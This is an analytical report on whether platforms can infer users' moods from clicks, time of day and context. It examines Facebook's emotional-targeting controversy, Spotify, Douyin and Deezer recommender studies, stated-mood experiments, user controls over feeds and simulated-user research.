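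Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) calls the newspaper's story misleading and says the company did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. According to Facebook, a researcher in Australia analyzed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and nobody used the analysis to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review process.

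The document could have been genuine without any such tool existing, because a company can promise more in a sales pitch than it has built. Aggregated data could show, for example, that teenagers write more about stress on Sunday evenings. An advertiser could then buy more advertisements on Sundays without Facebook knowing any individual teenager's mood, though that might still be objectionable.

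### Testimony and disclosures since 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy employee at Facebook, disputed the company's account before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. In testimony quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she said that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and that it shared this with advertisers. She suggested that if a girl deleted a selfie, for instance, an advertiser might see a good moment to sell her a beauty product.

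In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) says that emotional targeting was widespread during her years at the company. She says it drew on posts that people had written or deleted, photographs, comments, private conversations, activity elsewhere on the internet and information bought from data brokers. In support, she cites 2016 Facebook marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application about personality.

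Her testimony is first-hand evidence of how the company did business, but it doesn't establish how accurately Facebook could infer a teenager's mood. Advertisers can profit from very inaccurate guesses, and targeting based on those guesses could still do harm. Suppose 15 per cent of teenagers feel bad about themselves at any moment, and 30 per cent of those who have just deleted a selfie do. An advertiser who targeted teenagers after they deleted a selfie would be wrong about seven in ten of them, but would reach twice as many insecure teenagers as an untargeted ad would for the same money.

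Internal messages have since cast doubt on Facebook's denial. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee to Mark Zuckerberg, quotes messages sent while the company was preparing its response to *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then vice-president for global public policy, asked whether they could not confirm that Facebook did not target people by insecurity or feelings. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer. In another exchange, an employee wrote that there was "some level" of behavioural targeting.

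These messages suggest that Facebook was much too confident in its public denial. But they do not show that it had a tool for detecting emotions. It might have been unable to rule out targeting simply because advertisers can choose audiences by interest, and an audience interested in dieting, for example, may include many people who are insecure about their bodies. According to Grassley, Meta has responded to the recent allegations by pointing to its 2017 statement.

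*Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 letter in which three senators describe another document, a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study. The study examined the emotional behaviour of 1,000 respondents aged 13 to 24 and what led them to share material from brands. The presentation listed agencies, brands and customers among its intended audience. The senators say this appears to contradict the 2017 denial, but that conclusion is too strong. The study researched which emotions make young people share advertisements, which can help a company sell advertising but isn't a tool for finding people in a particular emotional state.

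The same letter says that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages Grassley published. In July 2025, the company sent his office research that was already public and directed staff to an updated policy on requests for new targeting categories. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote again in March that Meta still had not answered fully, and attached a list of internal documents they wanted. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2026) reports that Grassley was still asking in July. By then, Wynn-Williams had sued Meta. The senators' letters describe sales research, private doubts and unanswered questions, but no test that compares Facebook's guesses with what teenagers said they felt.

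### Patents

Patents are even weaker evidence, because a company can patent a method without building it or showing that it works well. The patent application Wynn-Williams cites describes inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from what people write and do on a social network. Emotional stability is a lasting trait, so even a perfect measure of it would not show which of Ruth's evenings was the bad one.

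Spotify obtained its best-known emotion patent, "Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal", in the United States in January 2021. It describes software that analyses a recording of a user's voice and surroundings to choose music. The software would use features such as intonation, stress and rhythm to estimate the speaker's current emotional state, such as happy, angry or sad. After the campaign group Access Now objected, Spotify replied in April 2021 that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to. Because the method depends on a microphone, it would not show what a company could learn from skips and replays.

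Products available now increasingly let people describe what they want. *Netflix introduces AI Discover to help with content discovery* (Tamanini) describes a feature that lets viewers explore recommendations by mood. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) notes that Facebook has accepted written descriptions of people's interests since October 2026.

### Clicks and the legal meaning of "emotion recognition"

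The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. Spotify's voice analysis would meet this definition, while a model that inferred sadness from likes, watch time and the subjects of videos generally would not. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition covers inferring emotion from the way someone types but not from the content of a text. By the same reasoning, it might cover software that inferred emotions from the force or rhythm of a person's taps, even though it would not cover software that used only a list of the videos they tapped. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces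 and education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Elsewhere it treats such systems as high-risk and requires those who use them to tell the people affected. A feed that guessed moods from clicks would not be subject to these rules, but the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age could still apply, as could data protection law.

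## What time of day and other recorded context reveal about mood

Besides clicks and watch time, platforms record the time of each request and usually the type of device and network. Engineers call this information context, and a context-aware recommender uses it as an input alongside the user and the item. Context is easy to collect, and many people feel different at midnight than at noon, so the hour might seem a convenient substitute for mood. Music services offer the best evidence, because people listen at all hours and software can measure how fast, loud or cheerful a song sounds.

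### Daily rhythms in music streaming

In *Global music streaming data reveal diurnal and seasonal patterns of affective preference*, Park, Thom and colleagues (2019) analysed 765 million Spotify plays by about a million people in 51 countries during 2016. They combined eleven audio measurements into a score for musical intensity, which is high for loud, danceable tracks and low for quiet acoustic ones. They compared each listener's choices at each hour with that listener's own average, so that the results would not depend on who was awake.

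Intensity was lowest at about 3:00, rose until 8:00, stayed high until 20:00 and then fell. The pattern was similar across continents and age groups, but small. Between 4:00 and 18:00, the average rose by 0.28 points for most listeners, while the paper's effect sizes imply that individual plays have a standard deviation of about 1.37. If you picked one play from each of those hours at random, the 18:00 play would be more intense only about 56 per cent of the time. Age made more difference than the hour, with teenagers averaging 0.68 points above people over 50. Season made less difference than the hour. Intensity peaked around midsummer, but day length explained less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the variance (a correlation of 0.029).

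None of these figures measures mood, because Park and colleagues had no reports of how listeners felt. They could only compare their data with earlier research on Twitter, where positive language dips at around 15:00. Music shows no such dip, as people keep choosing energetic songs all afternoon. The researchers suggest that listeners may use energetic music both to match a good mood and to offset a bad one. If so, someone playing an energetic song at 15:00 could be in either mood. *MeloTune* (2026) criticises current recommenders for treating a track's intensity as a proxy for the listener's arousal, which produces the same estimate for everyone who plays it.

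*Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference* (Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust, 2021) found a daily rhythm in 2.03 billion Spotify plays from an eight-week period. Software grouped the hours of the week by how similar their music was, producing five blocks (morning, afternoon, evening, night, and late night or early morning) that followed one another in the same order all week. But the average tempo in the five blocks ranged only from 122.3 to 122.8 beats per minute, a difference no listener would notice. The data also don't identify individuals, so part of the rhythm may come from different people listening at different hours.

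To see whether people recognise the pattern, Heggli and colleagues trained a neural network to assign playlists to the five blocks of the day, and 89 people tried it on 253 of their own playlists. They agreed with the network 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Participants saw the network's answer before giving their own, which may have encouraged agreement. They agreed on 82 per cent of the playlists assigned to the evening but only 35 per cent of those assigned to the late night.

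The results were less consistent for single songs. Another 176 people rated when they would want to hear tracks typical of each block. They preferred the morning and late-night tracks at the predicted times, but the "night" tracks at other times.

An average over millions of listeners can also hide strong individual routines. Someone who runs at 5:00 to loud music and someone who meditates at the same hour would partly cancel out. A company with both people's histories can learn each routine separately, so it could infer more about an individual from the hour than these averages suggest. But people's moods may not follow a routine even when their listening does. Hammelrath and colleagues' models used the time of day as an input, and even the best barely improved on each patient's own average.

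### The same listener at 8:00 and 23:00

*Mobile recommender systems* (2018) distinguishes three ways to use context: before the recommender makes its predictions, afterward, or inside the model itself. Suppose Ruth also uses a music service and played 100 songs on it last month. She played 80 of them around 8:00, on her way to work, of which 64 were upbeat and 16 quiet. She played the other 20 around 23:00, of which 4 were upbeat and 16 quiet. A recommender that ignored the hour would use only her overall record, in which 68 of the 100 songs were upbeat, and offer her mostly upbeat songs at both times.

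With pre-filtering, the service sets aside the morning plays before it makes recommendations for 23:00. Four-fifths of the remaining plays are quiet, so Ruth gets quiet songs. *Time-Aware Music Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a version that builds several "micro-profiles" of each user for different times. But pre-filtering leaves the service only 20 songs from which to infer Ruth's late-night taste.

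With post-filtering, the main model uses all 100 plays and a later step adjusts the results. Suppose the model scores an upbeat song at 0.68 and a quiet one at 0.32, and the later step multiplies each score by the share of Ruth's plays at that hour that are the same kind of song. At 23:00 the quiet song ranks first, with 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.26 against 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the upbeat one. At 8:00 the upbeat song ranks first, with 0.54 against 0.06. This method keeps the full history, but it can only reorder songs already on the main model's list.

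The third method, contextual modelling, is the most flexible of the three and the hardest to get right. It adds the hour to the model's inputs, so the model can learn that 22:50 is close to 23:00, or use data from other listeners whose taste changes in the same way at night.

Spotify's daylist, launched in 2023, is a playlist that changes several times a day to match what the listener usually plays at that time and on that day of the week. Its titles often include mood words, which describe the kind of music rather than a measurement of the listener's mood.

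Any of these methods would probably suit Ruth well on an ordinary evening, but they would offer her the same quiet songs on the evening of her brother's call, because the call hasn't changed her record for 23:00.

### How much context improves recommendations

Casper Hansen, Christian Hansen and colleagues studied two months of listening by 200,000 Spotify users to test the value of context, in a paper that forms a chapter of *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021). They found that a person's sessions from the same part of the day, or on the same device, resembled each other more than sessions chosen at random. People also skipped more when a session was further from their usual taste. The researchers hoped that a model that could anticipate such sessions would satisfy listeners better.

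Before a session's first song, their model predicts what kind of music the session will contain. In one test, it ranked the 100 different tracks a person had played most recently. Its score (mean average precision, from 0 to 1) was higher when the tracks the person was about to play were nearer the top. The model scored 0.1518 using only previous sessions. Adding the day, the hour and the device raised this to 0.1527, a gain of 0.6 per cent. The gain is probably so small partly because recent sessions already carry some of the same information.

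The source of the current session's music, such as the user's own playlist or the top charts, helped far more. When the researchers also gave the model this information, the score rose from 0.1574 to 0.1777, or 13 per cent. A person who opens a particular list has already made a choice, which is a better guide to what they want than the time of day. But the service learns of that choice too late to use it for the first screen the person sees.

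The same study included a simple test of pre-filtering. The researchers predicted a session by averaging either all of a person's past sessions or only those in the same context. The same-context average better distinguished the current session from the 19 before it but ranked the 100 tracks slightly worse (0.1199 against 0.1225), so the loss from discarding data roughly cancelled the gain from using context.

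Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has a music service that has worked on this problem for several years. Its first "clock", which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interest Clock*, summarises a user's favourite genres, moods and languages for each of the 24 hours, using the last 30 days. The "moods" here are labels on songs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Interest Clock*, point out that this summary can change abruptly between 7:59 and 8:01, and that two users with the same favourite categories get the same one. Their replacement searches a history of about 10,000 actions for the 100 most relevant to the song under consideration, using the score:

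relevance = similarity of the two songs + closeness in time of day

Closeness depends only on the time of day, so 23:00 and 1:00 count as two hours apart regardless of the date. The model learns from data how much weight to give each gap.

The table compares these results with the Spotify ones. For Douyin, the AUC measures how well the model predicts whether someone will finish a song.

| Service | Context added | Measure | Without | With |
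|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Day, hour and device | Mean average precision | 0.1518 | 0.1527 |
| Spotify | Source of the current session | Mean average precision | 0.1574 | 0.1777 |
| Douyin Music | Hour as a plain input | AUC | 0.6643 | 0.6631 |
| Douyin Music | Best version of the earlier clock | AUC | 0.6643 | 0.6695 |
| Douyin Music | Long-term clock | AUC | 0.6643 | 0.6720 |

Using the plain hour made predictions slightly worse. Douyin trains its model continuously on new data, so at 8:00 every training example comes from 8:00, and the model adapts to the morning and loses what it learned about the night. The long-term clock avoids this, though some of its advantage over the earlier clock may come from using a year of history instead of a month.

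In a live test of over a month, the long-term clock increased the number of days on which people used the app by 0.122 per cent, or about one extra day for every 820. Zhu and colleagues call this remarkable, because a typical improvement to the system adds about 0.05 per cent. Dislikes also fell by 0.68 per cent. These gains are useful to a company with more than 10 million daily listeners, but we would expect much larger ones if the hour revealed most of what people want at a given moment.

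A clock of this kind could also be slow to adapt to a change in someone's life. If Ruth started working nights, she might want lively music at 23:00 to stay awake. The closeness term would give last winter's bedtime songs the same weight as the songs she played yesterday, because she played both at 23:00. Other parts of the recommender, which follow recent plays and skips, would have to correct for this.

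Newer systems combine context with other data, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, that uses a listener's plays, skips, likes and dislikes together with the context of each request. On smart speakers it increased listening time by 6.30 per cent and likes by 11.42 per cent, but those figures are for the whole system. A family may also share one speaker, and then it is unclear whose mood the record could reveal.

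*Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that predicts when during a short video someone will act, for example by liking it. Favouring videos that people are likely to like after watching for a while raised watch time by 0.13 per cent and interactions by 3.5 per cent. According to the paper, actions cluster around a video's emotional highlights. Their timing therefore gives some information about how Ruth responds to a video, but she might respond the same way on a good or a bad evening.

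### Guessing the situation

A service could guess what a person is doing and choose music to suit it. Ibrahim, Epure and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Device and Audio Data to Tag Music with User-Aware Listening Contexts*, tried this at Deezer, a French streaming company, with data from France and Brazil. Their model received the time, the day, the type of device and network, and the user's age, country and gender. It chose among twelve situations: work, gym, party, sleep, morning, run, night, dance, car, train, relax and club.

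For people in its training data, the model identified the correct situation 40 per cent of the time and had it among its top three predictions 68 per cent of the time. For new users, its first prediction was right 25 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among twelve equally common situations would be right 8 per cent of the time, so the model performed well above chance. A phone screen can show about three predictions, and the user can then pick the right one.

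The researchers had no direct record of what people were doing. They took the situation from the playlist's title, so someone who played a "sleep" playlist while working at a desk was labelled "sleep". Some listening labelled "car" came from devices on a wired network, which suggests that some labels were wrong. The model tended to confuse night, sleep and relax because these situations produce similar device data. *Music we move to* cites research showing that songs people use for sleep are generally softer and slower than other music, so what someone plays could help to separate a few of these cases.

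Even correctly identifying a user's situation would not reveal how they feel. "Relax" is the situation closest to a mood, but people may look for relaxing music because they are calm or because they are anxious and want to calm down.

### Films with the viewer's mood on record

LDOS-CoMoDa, a well-known data set from the University of Ljubljana, includes viewers' moods. It contains people's ratings of films from 1 to 5 and twelve facts about the circumstances in which they watched. *Mobile recommender systems* gives its size as 95 users and 961 films, and *A new approach of contextual recommendation* (2018) lists its fields. A platform could record or look up the time, type of day, season, location and weather. But it would normally have to ask viewers for their mood, which the data set records as positive, neutral or negative, as well as their dominant emotion and their emotion at the end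 of the film.

The difference between mood and emotion matters when researchers use these data. A viewer's emotion at the end of a film is partly a response to the film, and a viewer who ends up delighted will probably give it a high rating. Giving a model this emotion can therefore improve its rating predictions without making it more useful for recommending films, because nobody can know the final emotion when choosing what to watch. The viewer's mood beforehand would be a fair input, and a recommender could use it if viewers were able to state it.

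LDOS-CoMoDa is tiny beside Douyin's 20 billion records. *MovieMat* (2022), which uses it to test a film recommender, says that research on context is usually very difficult because the data are hard to collect. Platforms, by contrast, get the time of day with every request, which helps to explain why the largest studies test the value of knowing the time rather than the user's mood.

### Three listeners at 3:10

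Large recommendation services mostly do use context, but the context they record describes a user's situation rather than the user's feelings. Spotify researchers, Douyin and Yandex have built context into their models. *End-to-End User and Item Embeddings*, an Amazon Music paper by Rauch, Bellini and colleagues, describes ranking with contextual information as typical of the industry. Kuaishou's OneRec takes in the time stamps of recent videos.

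People in different moods can leave nearly identical logs. For example, three people might open a music app at 3:10 a.m. on a Saturday. One can't sleep after a call from her brother and wants something loud to drown out her thoughts. Another is a nurse on a night shift who wants to stay alert during a break. The third is a student choosing songs at a party. Each uses a phone on a home or workplace wifi network, plays eight energetic songs and skips two slow ones. Their logs for that session differ only in the song titles.

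Heggli and colleagues suggest that their network did badly on late-night playlists because different kinds of people are awake at that hour. These may include shift workers, early risers, people coming home from a party and people with a flight to catch. The variety of music in their data rose sharply during the night, and across the 24 hours it correlated moderately (0.47) with the variety of activities Americans reported in a separate survey.

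If the nurse listens at 3:10 several times a week, a longer history would let the company recognise a routine and learn what she likes to hear during a shift. For Ruth and the student, it would show only that being awake and listening at this hour is unusual. That may be a good reason for a recommender to rely less on their ordinary habits. But it is strong evidence of a low mood only if such nights are much rarer when the person feels well, which may not be the case, as the student's party shows.

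More detailed context could also separate those two. The student's phone might be connected to a loudspeaker at an unfamiliar address, while Ruth's is at home and barely moving. A company could reasonably guess from this that Ruth is in bed and awake. But she might be awake because she is leaving on holiday in the morning, and the hour, place and phone movements would be the same.

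## Recommending when the user states a mood

A music service that can't tell whether Ruth is awake because of bad news or an early flight could ask her how she feels. Her answer would let the company avoid the inversion problem and help it measure how much knowing a user's mood improves recommendations. If recommendations hardly improve when users state their mood, they will improve even less when software guesses it and is often wrong.

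### Six listeners and two sets of recommendations

In an undergraduate thesis, *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, Zeng (2025) tested the idea with six people. They logged in to a website with their Spotify accounts and chose a mood, such as relaxed, sad or angry. The website picked some of their most-played songs at random, looked up similar songs on the music site Last.fm, and made two recommendations, one based on similarity alone and one that also used the chosen mood. Participants rated both from 1 to 5 without being told which was which.

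To use the mood, the website treats it as a point on two scales from 0 to 1, valence and energy (the thesis's term for arousal). Each song is also a point on these scales. The website could recommend the songs closest to the mood, but then someone who was often sad would keep getting the same ones. It draws songs at random instead, with closer songs more likely to come up:

weight of a song = exp(−distance from the mood / *k*)

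A song's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all songs. Suppose Ruth's mood is 0.2 for valence and 0.3 for energy, and there are only three songs to choose from. The thesis gives the valence and energy of each:

| Song | Valence | Energy | Distance | Chance, *k* = 0.2 | Chance, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Last Words of a Shooting Star" (Mitski) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 83% | 35% |
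| "I'm Yours" (Jason Mraz) | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 13% | 33% |
| "Love Me Not" (Ravyn Lenae) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 4% | 32% |

The mood's influence depends heavily on *k*. The thesis illustrates the method with a *k* of 5, which gives even the most distant possible song 75 per cent of the weight of a perfect match. If the experiment also used that value, the mood can have had little influence on the choice of songs.

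The recommendations that used mood averaged a rating of 3.59, compared with 2.67 for the baseline. They were rated 4 or 5 in 17 of 27 cases, compared with 7 of 27 for the baseline. Zeng calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time, but the calculation is valid only if all 54 ratings are independent, and they came from six people. If each person counted once, even a unanimous preference for the mood version would arise by chance 3 per cent of the time.

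The blinding was also weak, because someone who asks for relaxing music and hears one gentle song and one loud one can easily guess which recommendation used the mood. The baseline was much simpler than a commercial recommender, which would also use recent plays and the time of day, so a streaming service might gain less from using stated mood.

The average rating rose from 2.33 to 5.00 for "relaxed" and from 2.00 to 4.00 for "sad", but stayed at 2.67 for "distressed". Each average comes from about three ratings, so the differences between moods could easily be luck. The averages in *Mood-Aware Music Recommendation* (Zeng and Umrawal, 2026) match these results for all nine moods, so that paper appears to describe the same experiment, not a replication. Zeng and Umrawal call the evidence preliminary.

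The thesis also calls the chosen mood both the user's "desired mood" and a "self-reported mood", so it is unclear whether a participant who chose "sad" felt sad or wanted to hear sad songs. If they wanted sad songs, the higher ratings show only that people like recommendations that match what they asked for.

Zeng asked the listeners themselves, but *Emotion-aware Personalized Music Recommendation with a Heterogeneity-aware Deep Bayesian Network* (2024) describes a test that used three hired raters instead. They heard a song that someone had chosen while feeling a certain emotion, then had to guess which of two lists that person would have preferred.

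### Choosing a mood on Deezer

Deezer has offered a choice of moods to millions of people. Its Flow feature plays an endless personalised mix, and users complained that it played songs "at the wrong time". Some liked calm music while they worked, for example, but not at a Friday night party. Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues (2022) say in *Flow Moods* that users found it hard to redirect the mix with likes and skips. In October 2021, Deezer added a wheel with six options: Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, and You & Me.

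Deezer's music experts first labelled thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each mood. A neural network then converted the sound of every song into 256 numbers, and six classifiers learned from the experts' labels to turn those numbers into a score for each mood. When Ruth chooses Chill, Flow Moods looks for songs close to her usual taste and keeps only those whose Chill score is above a fixed threshold. If too few remain, it plays songs Deezer selected in advance. The mood scores are the same for every user, so a song that soothes most people but irritates Ruth would still count as Chill for her.

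Deezer says that a larger share of its users now listen through Flow, but has not published the figures. It did publish data on how people used the wheel over two weeks in April 2022. Motivation was always the most popular option, Party rose on Fridays and at weekends, and Focus was more common on weekdays. People seem to choose according to what they are doing as much as how they feel. Bontempelli and colleagues deliberately define "mood" broadly enough to include activities.

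Deezer's wheel is best understood as a way to request a kind of music. Deezer recommends Melancholy to people "in the mood for a good cry", and Ruth might choose it after her brother's call. But she might also choose Chill, or Party to take her mind off his news. Deezer would know what to play in each case without knowing how she felt.

Some of the benefit may also come from feeling in control. *Moodplay* (Andjelkovic, Parra and O'Donovan, 2018) tested four versions of an artist recommender on 279 people. One version showed a plain list, and another let people change the list by dragging a marker around a map of moods. Both used the same algorithm, but people rated the marker version's accuracy at 49.8 out of 100, compared with 36.2 for the plain list. Their ratings of the recommended artists did not clearly differ.

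### What a sad listener wants

Even if a service knows Ruth is sad, it still has to decide what to play. The best-known theory on this question is mood management theory, which the psychologist Dolf Zillmann set out in 1988. According to Zillmann, people choose entertainment that ends bad moods and prolongs good ones, often without realising it. If he is right, bored people will choose something exciting and stressed people something calm. People who are upset will choose something pleasant and absorbing that doesn't remind them of the cause, which for Ruth would mean a comedy that doesn't feature hospitals.

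Some experiments support the theory. In 2002, Silvia Knobloch and Zillmann put people in good, neutral or bad moods and let them choose songs from a digital jukebox. Those in bad moods spent longer listening to energetic, joyful songs than those in good moods did.

But many sad people choose sad music. In a 2014 survey of 772 people by Liila Taruffi and Stefan Koelsch, respondents often reported listening to it when they were distressed or lonely, and it produced nostalgia more often than any other feeling, including sadness. Yoon and colleagues found in 2020 that people with depression were more likely than others to choose sad music, commonly because they found it calming.

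These listeners may be managing their moods too, if the sad song comforts them. But if mood management theory covers them, it becomes much less useful to a recommender. It would then predict that Ruth will choose whatever makes her feel better, without predicting what that is.

Moodplay's users also stated their mood before they began. Those who reported "unease", a category that includes sadness and anger, added much the same kinds of artist to their profiles as everyone else. Mood made a small difference to which recommended artists they rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the artists rated by uneasy users averaged 0.20 for unease, compared with 0.16 for other users, and 0.26 for vitality, compared with 0.29 or 0.30. A service that gave uneasy people only uneasy music would therefore greatly exaggerate their preference for it.

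Mood predicts so little partly because people in the same mood use music for different purposes. *The BEATS Dataset* (2026), a study of how listeners' bodies respond to music in daily life, sorts playlists into music for improving mood and reducing stress, music for introspection, and music for motivation at work or study. If Ruth rates her mood 3 out of 10, she might want to cheer herself up, think about her father or finish a report by the morning, and the service can't determine which from that rating alone.

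The same variety is a problem for *Mapping Emotional Dynamics Through Music Consumption Patterns*, which proposes to track people's feelings over time from their listening history.

### Matching a mood and changing it

A service can match Ruth's mood using only the sound of a song, but to change her mood it has to predict how the song will affect her feelings. *BEAMERS* (2022) describes a system for regulating emotions with music that uses two pairs of scores for each song. One pair rates the valence and arousal the song expresses, and the other comes from listeners, who rate how the song changed their own feelings. A mournful song that comforts Ruth would score low for the valence it expresses and high for the change it produces.

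Few services collect the reports needed to learn such effects, but LUCID does. This Canadian company's apps serve both ordinary listeners and clinical users, many of whom have dementia or mild cognitive impairment. LUCID asks users to rate their valence and arousal before each session and, optionally, afterwards. In *Affective Music Recommendation*, Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026) used data from 939 people and 8,784 sessions, of which 5,319 had a rating at the end. They trained a model to predict that final rating and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

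| Information given to the model | Valence afterwards, R² | Arousal afterwards, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.6% | 37.9% |
| Everything except the song under consideration | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| Everything except past feedback | 3.2% | −0.5% |

Past feedback includes mood reports, likes and dislikes, and how much of each song the person played. Chan and colleagues removed all of these together, so the table does not show how much the mood reports contributed. They probably account for most of the contribution from past feedback, because someone who starts a session at 3 out of 10 will often end it near 3. The full model explains far more than the phone and watch models in the daily-life studies could for new users, but those models had no mood reports from those users.

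The middle row is more worrying for a recommender, because the model predicted about as well without information about the song as with it. The model could forecast how people would feel, but it had learned little about which songs would make them feel better, and the song is the only thing a recommender can choose. Music may still affect mood. One song is only part of a session, and LUCID's existing software may have chosen such similar songs for people in similar moods that the model had few contrasts to learn from.

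Chan and colleagues then used the model to train a new recommender. Compared with software that imitated LUCID's existing system, it raised predicted valence by 4.0 per cent and predicted arousal by 3.7 per cent. They used the same model to train the recommender and to score it, so, as they acknowledge, the recommender may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes. They tested it only in simulation because a person with dementia may be unable to skip a distressing song or tell anyone about it. That is a good reason for caution, but it means the effect on listeners is unknown.

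The recommender's goal also shows why knowing a user's mood isn't enough. This test rewarded it for raising both valence and arousal, but LUCID's apps have calm and sleep modes, and someone trying to fall asleep needs lower arousal. Chan and colleagues suggest that a future version could change its goal to match what the user wants.

### Requests in the user's own words

A written request can include the mood, the purpose and anything to leave out. Ruth could type "I've had bad news, so show me something funny and nothing about hospitals". Several services now accept such requests, although most of their controls cover subjects rather than moods.

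Facebook's written control lets users describe their interests and give feedback on recommendations. According to Trattner, a language model interprets what people write, and the feed can change within the same session. Instagram started with a more structured control. Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign* describes an icon in Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, that opens a list of inferred interests. Users can confirm or remove these and add their own. The control now also covers Instagram's main feed and Explore page.

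On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make requests to the algorithm in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". At launch in February 2026, each request lasted three days. Threads also has a control called Your Algorithm. The rationale in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* is that people feel less agency as software gets better at predicting what they want, since most of what they see now comes from accounts they never chose to follow.

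Netflix's AI Discover comes closer to asking about mood, and Tamanini says it also takes account of a viewer's interests and available time. Including time is sensible, because a viewer with 25 minutes before bed can't finish a three-hour film, even if it suits their mood.

Music services can attach a request to a single playlist. Spotify's Prompted Playlist, which it began testing in December 2025, combines a written description with the user's listening history, and the user can have it refresh daily or weekly. *Text2Playlist* (Delcluze et al., 2025) describes a similar tool at Deezer. About 80 per cent of searches on Deezer are for a particular song, album or artist, and its search bar was designed for those. Users looking for something broader had to sort through the results and build a playlist by hand. A playlist limits where a request applies, but a feed does not, so the company running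 the feed has to decide how long a request such as "nothing about hospitals" should last.

### When later clicks contradict a request

Meta says that it combines Facebook users' instructions with existing signals. Suppose Ruth asks for fewer videos about illness, and the recommender subtracts 1 from the score of every such video. One that would have scored 1.8 now scores 0.8 and ranks below a cooking video at 1.2. Over the next few days, she comes across two videos about her father's condition and watches them to the end. The model now predicts that she will watch more of them, so the next one scores 2.4, or 1.4 after the penalty, and ranks above the cooking video, even though Ruth never withdrew her request. These numbers are invented, but any fixed penalty can fail in this way without anyone at the company deciding to ignore the request.

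Trattner argues that a deliberate request should carry more weight than this. In Trattner's example, a friend is being tested for a serious illness, and you spend two weeks reading about it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing you content about the illness because you behaved like someone who wanted to know about it.

Trattner makes three main proposals. If a user pauses or removes a subject, it should not reappear during the stated period unless the user deliberately changes the setting. Users should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their preferences. Platforms should explain what they will show instead. If a user asks to "show less" of a subject, the platform could still adapt to later behaviour, as long as the company makes that clear.

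The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback controls with lasting effects.

Strict exclusions can fail because people change their minds without updating their settings. Ruth might ask for no videos about illness in October but badly want information in December, when her father needs an operation. The exclusion would then hide what she needs, though she could still search for it. Trattner insists on a stated duration, which largely solves this problem and suits moods especially well. A user may want "nothing sad" for one evening but "nothing about this illness" for months.

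Trattner doesn't measure how often platforms override their users' instructions, but proposes tests that would, such as checking whether an excluded topic returns early. These tests would show whether the controls work as promised but, as Trattner acknowledges, not whether they improve anyone's mood.

### Simulated users with moods

Since real users' mood reports are scarce, some researchers simulate users with moods. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) presents ESMR, a recommender designed to make users' emotions more stable. The study simulates 1,000 people using a video app for 30 days. On most days, ESMR chooses videos it predicts people will watch. After three days in a row of negative or neutral feelings, it switches to reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error, with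 extra reward when the user's emotion improves.

Software sorted the simulated users' daily engagement records into five clusters, and the researchers named each cluster after an emotion. High interaction with steady viewing became "happy", a burst of likes and shares became "excited", and a lot of scrolling with little watching became "stressed". A second model then predicted these labels with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but it learned from the same engagement data that had defined them, so its accuracy is not evidence that it can detect emotions.

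If these labels were applied to real people, someone who scrolled quickly while waiting for a train might count as stressed. Ruth, who watched steadily and liked the dog video on her bad evening, might count as happy. The labels also undermine ESMR's purpose. If "happy" means interacting a lot, making people happy means making them interact more, which ordinary recommenders are already designed to do.

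The reported benefits are also inconsistent. In the main results, ESMR cut the average number of days in negative states from 5.22 to 2.14. In a later comparison, ESMR's users spent 14.98 days in such states, and removing the reward for emotional improvement raised the number only to 15.45. Jain and colleagues say that removing the reward also slowed recovery, but in their figures recovery was slightly faster without it (7.74 days against 7.82).

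*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, a system that creates more realistic simulated users. A language model writes a daily schedule for each one, including where they are, what they are doing, and their mood and energy. Each is also matched to a real user of a film, book, game or shopping site. When shown 20 films, half of which the real person had rated, the simulated users identified the right ones 82.4 per cent of the time. Another language model rated their behaviour on the film site 4.60 out of 5 for how human it seemed.

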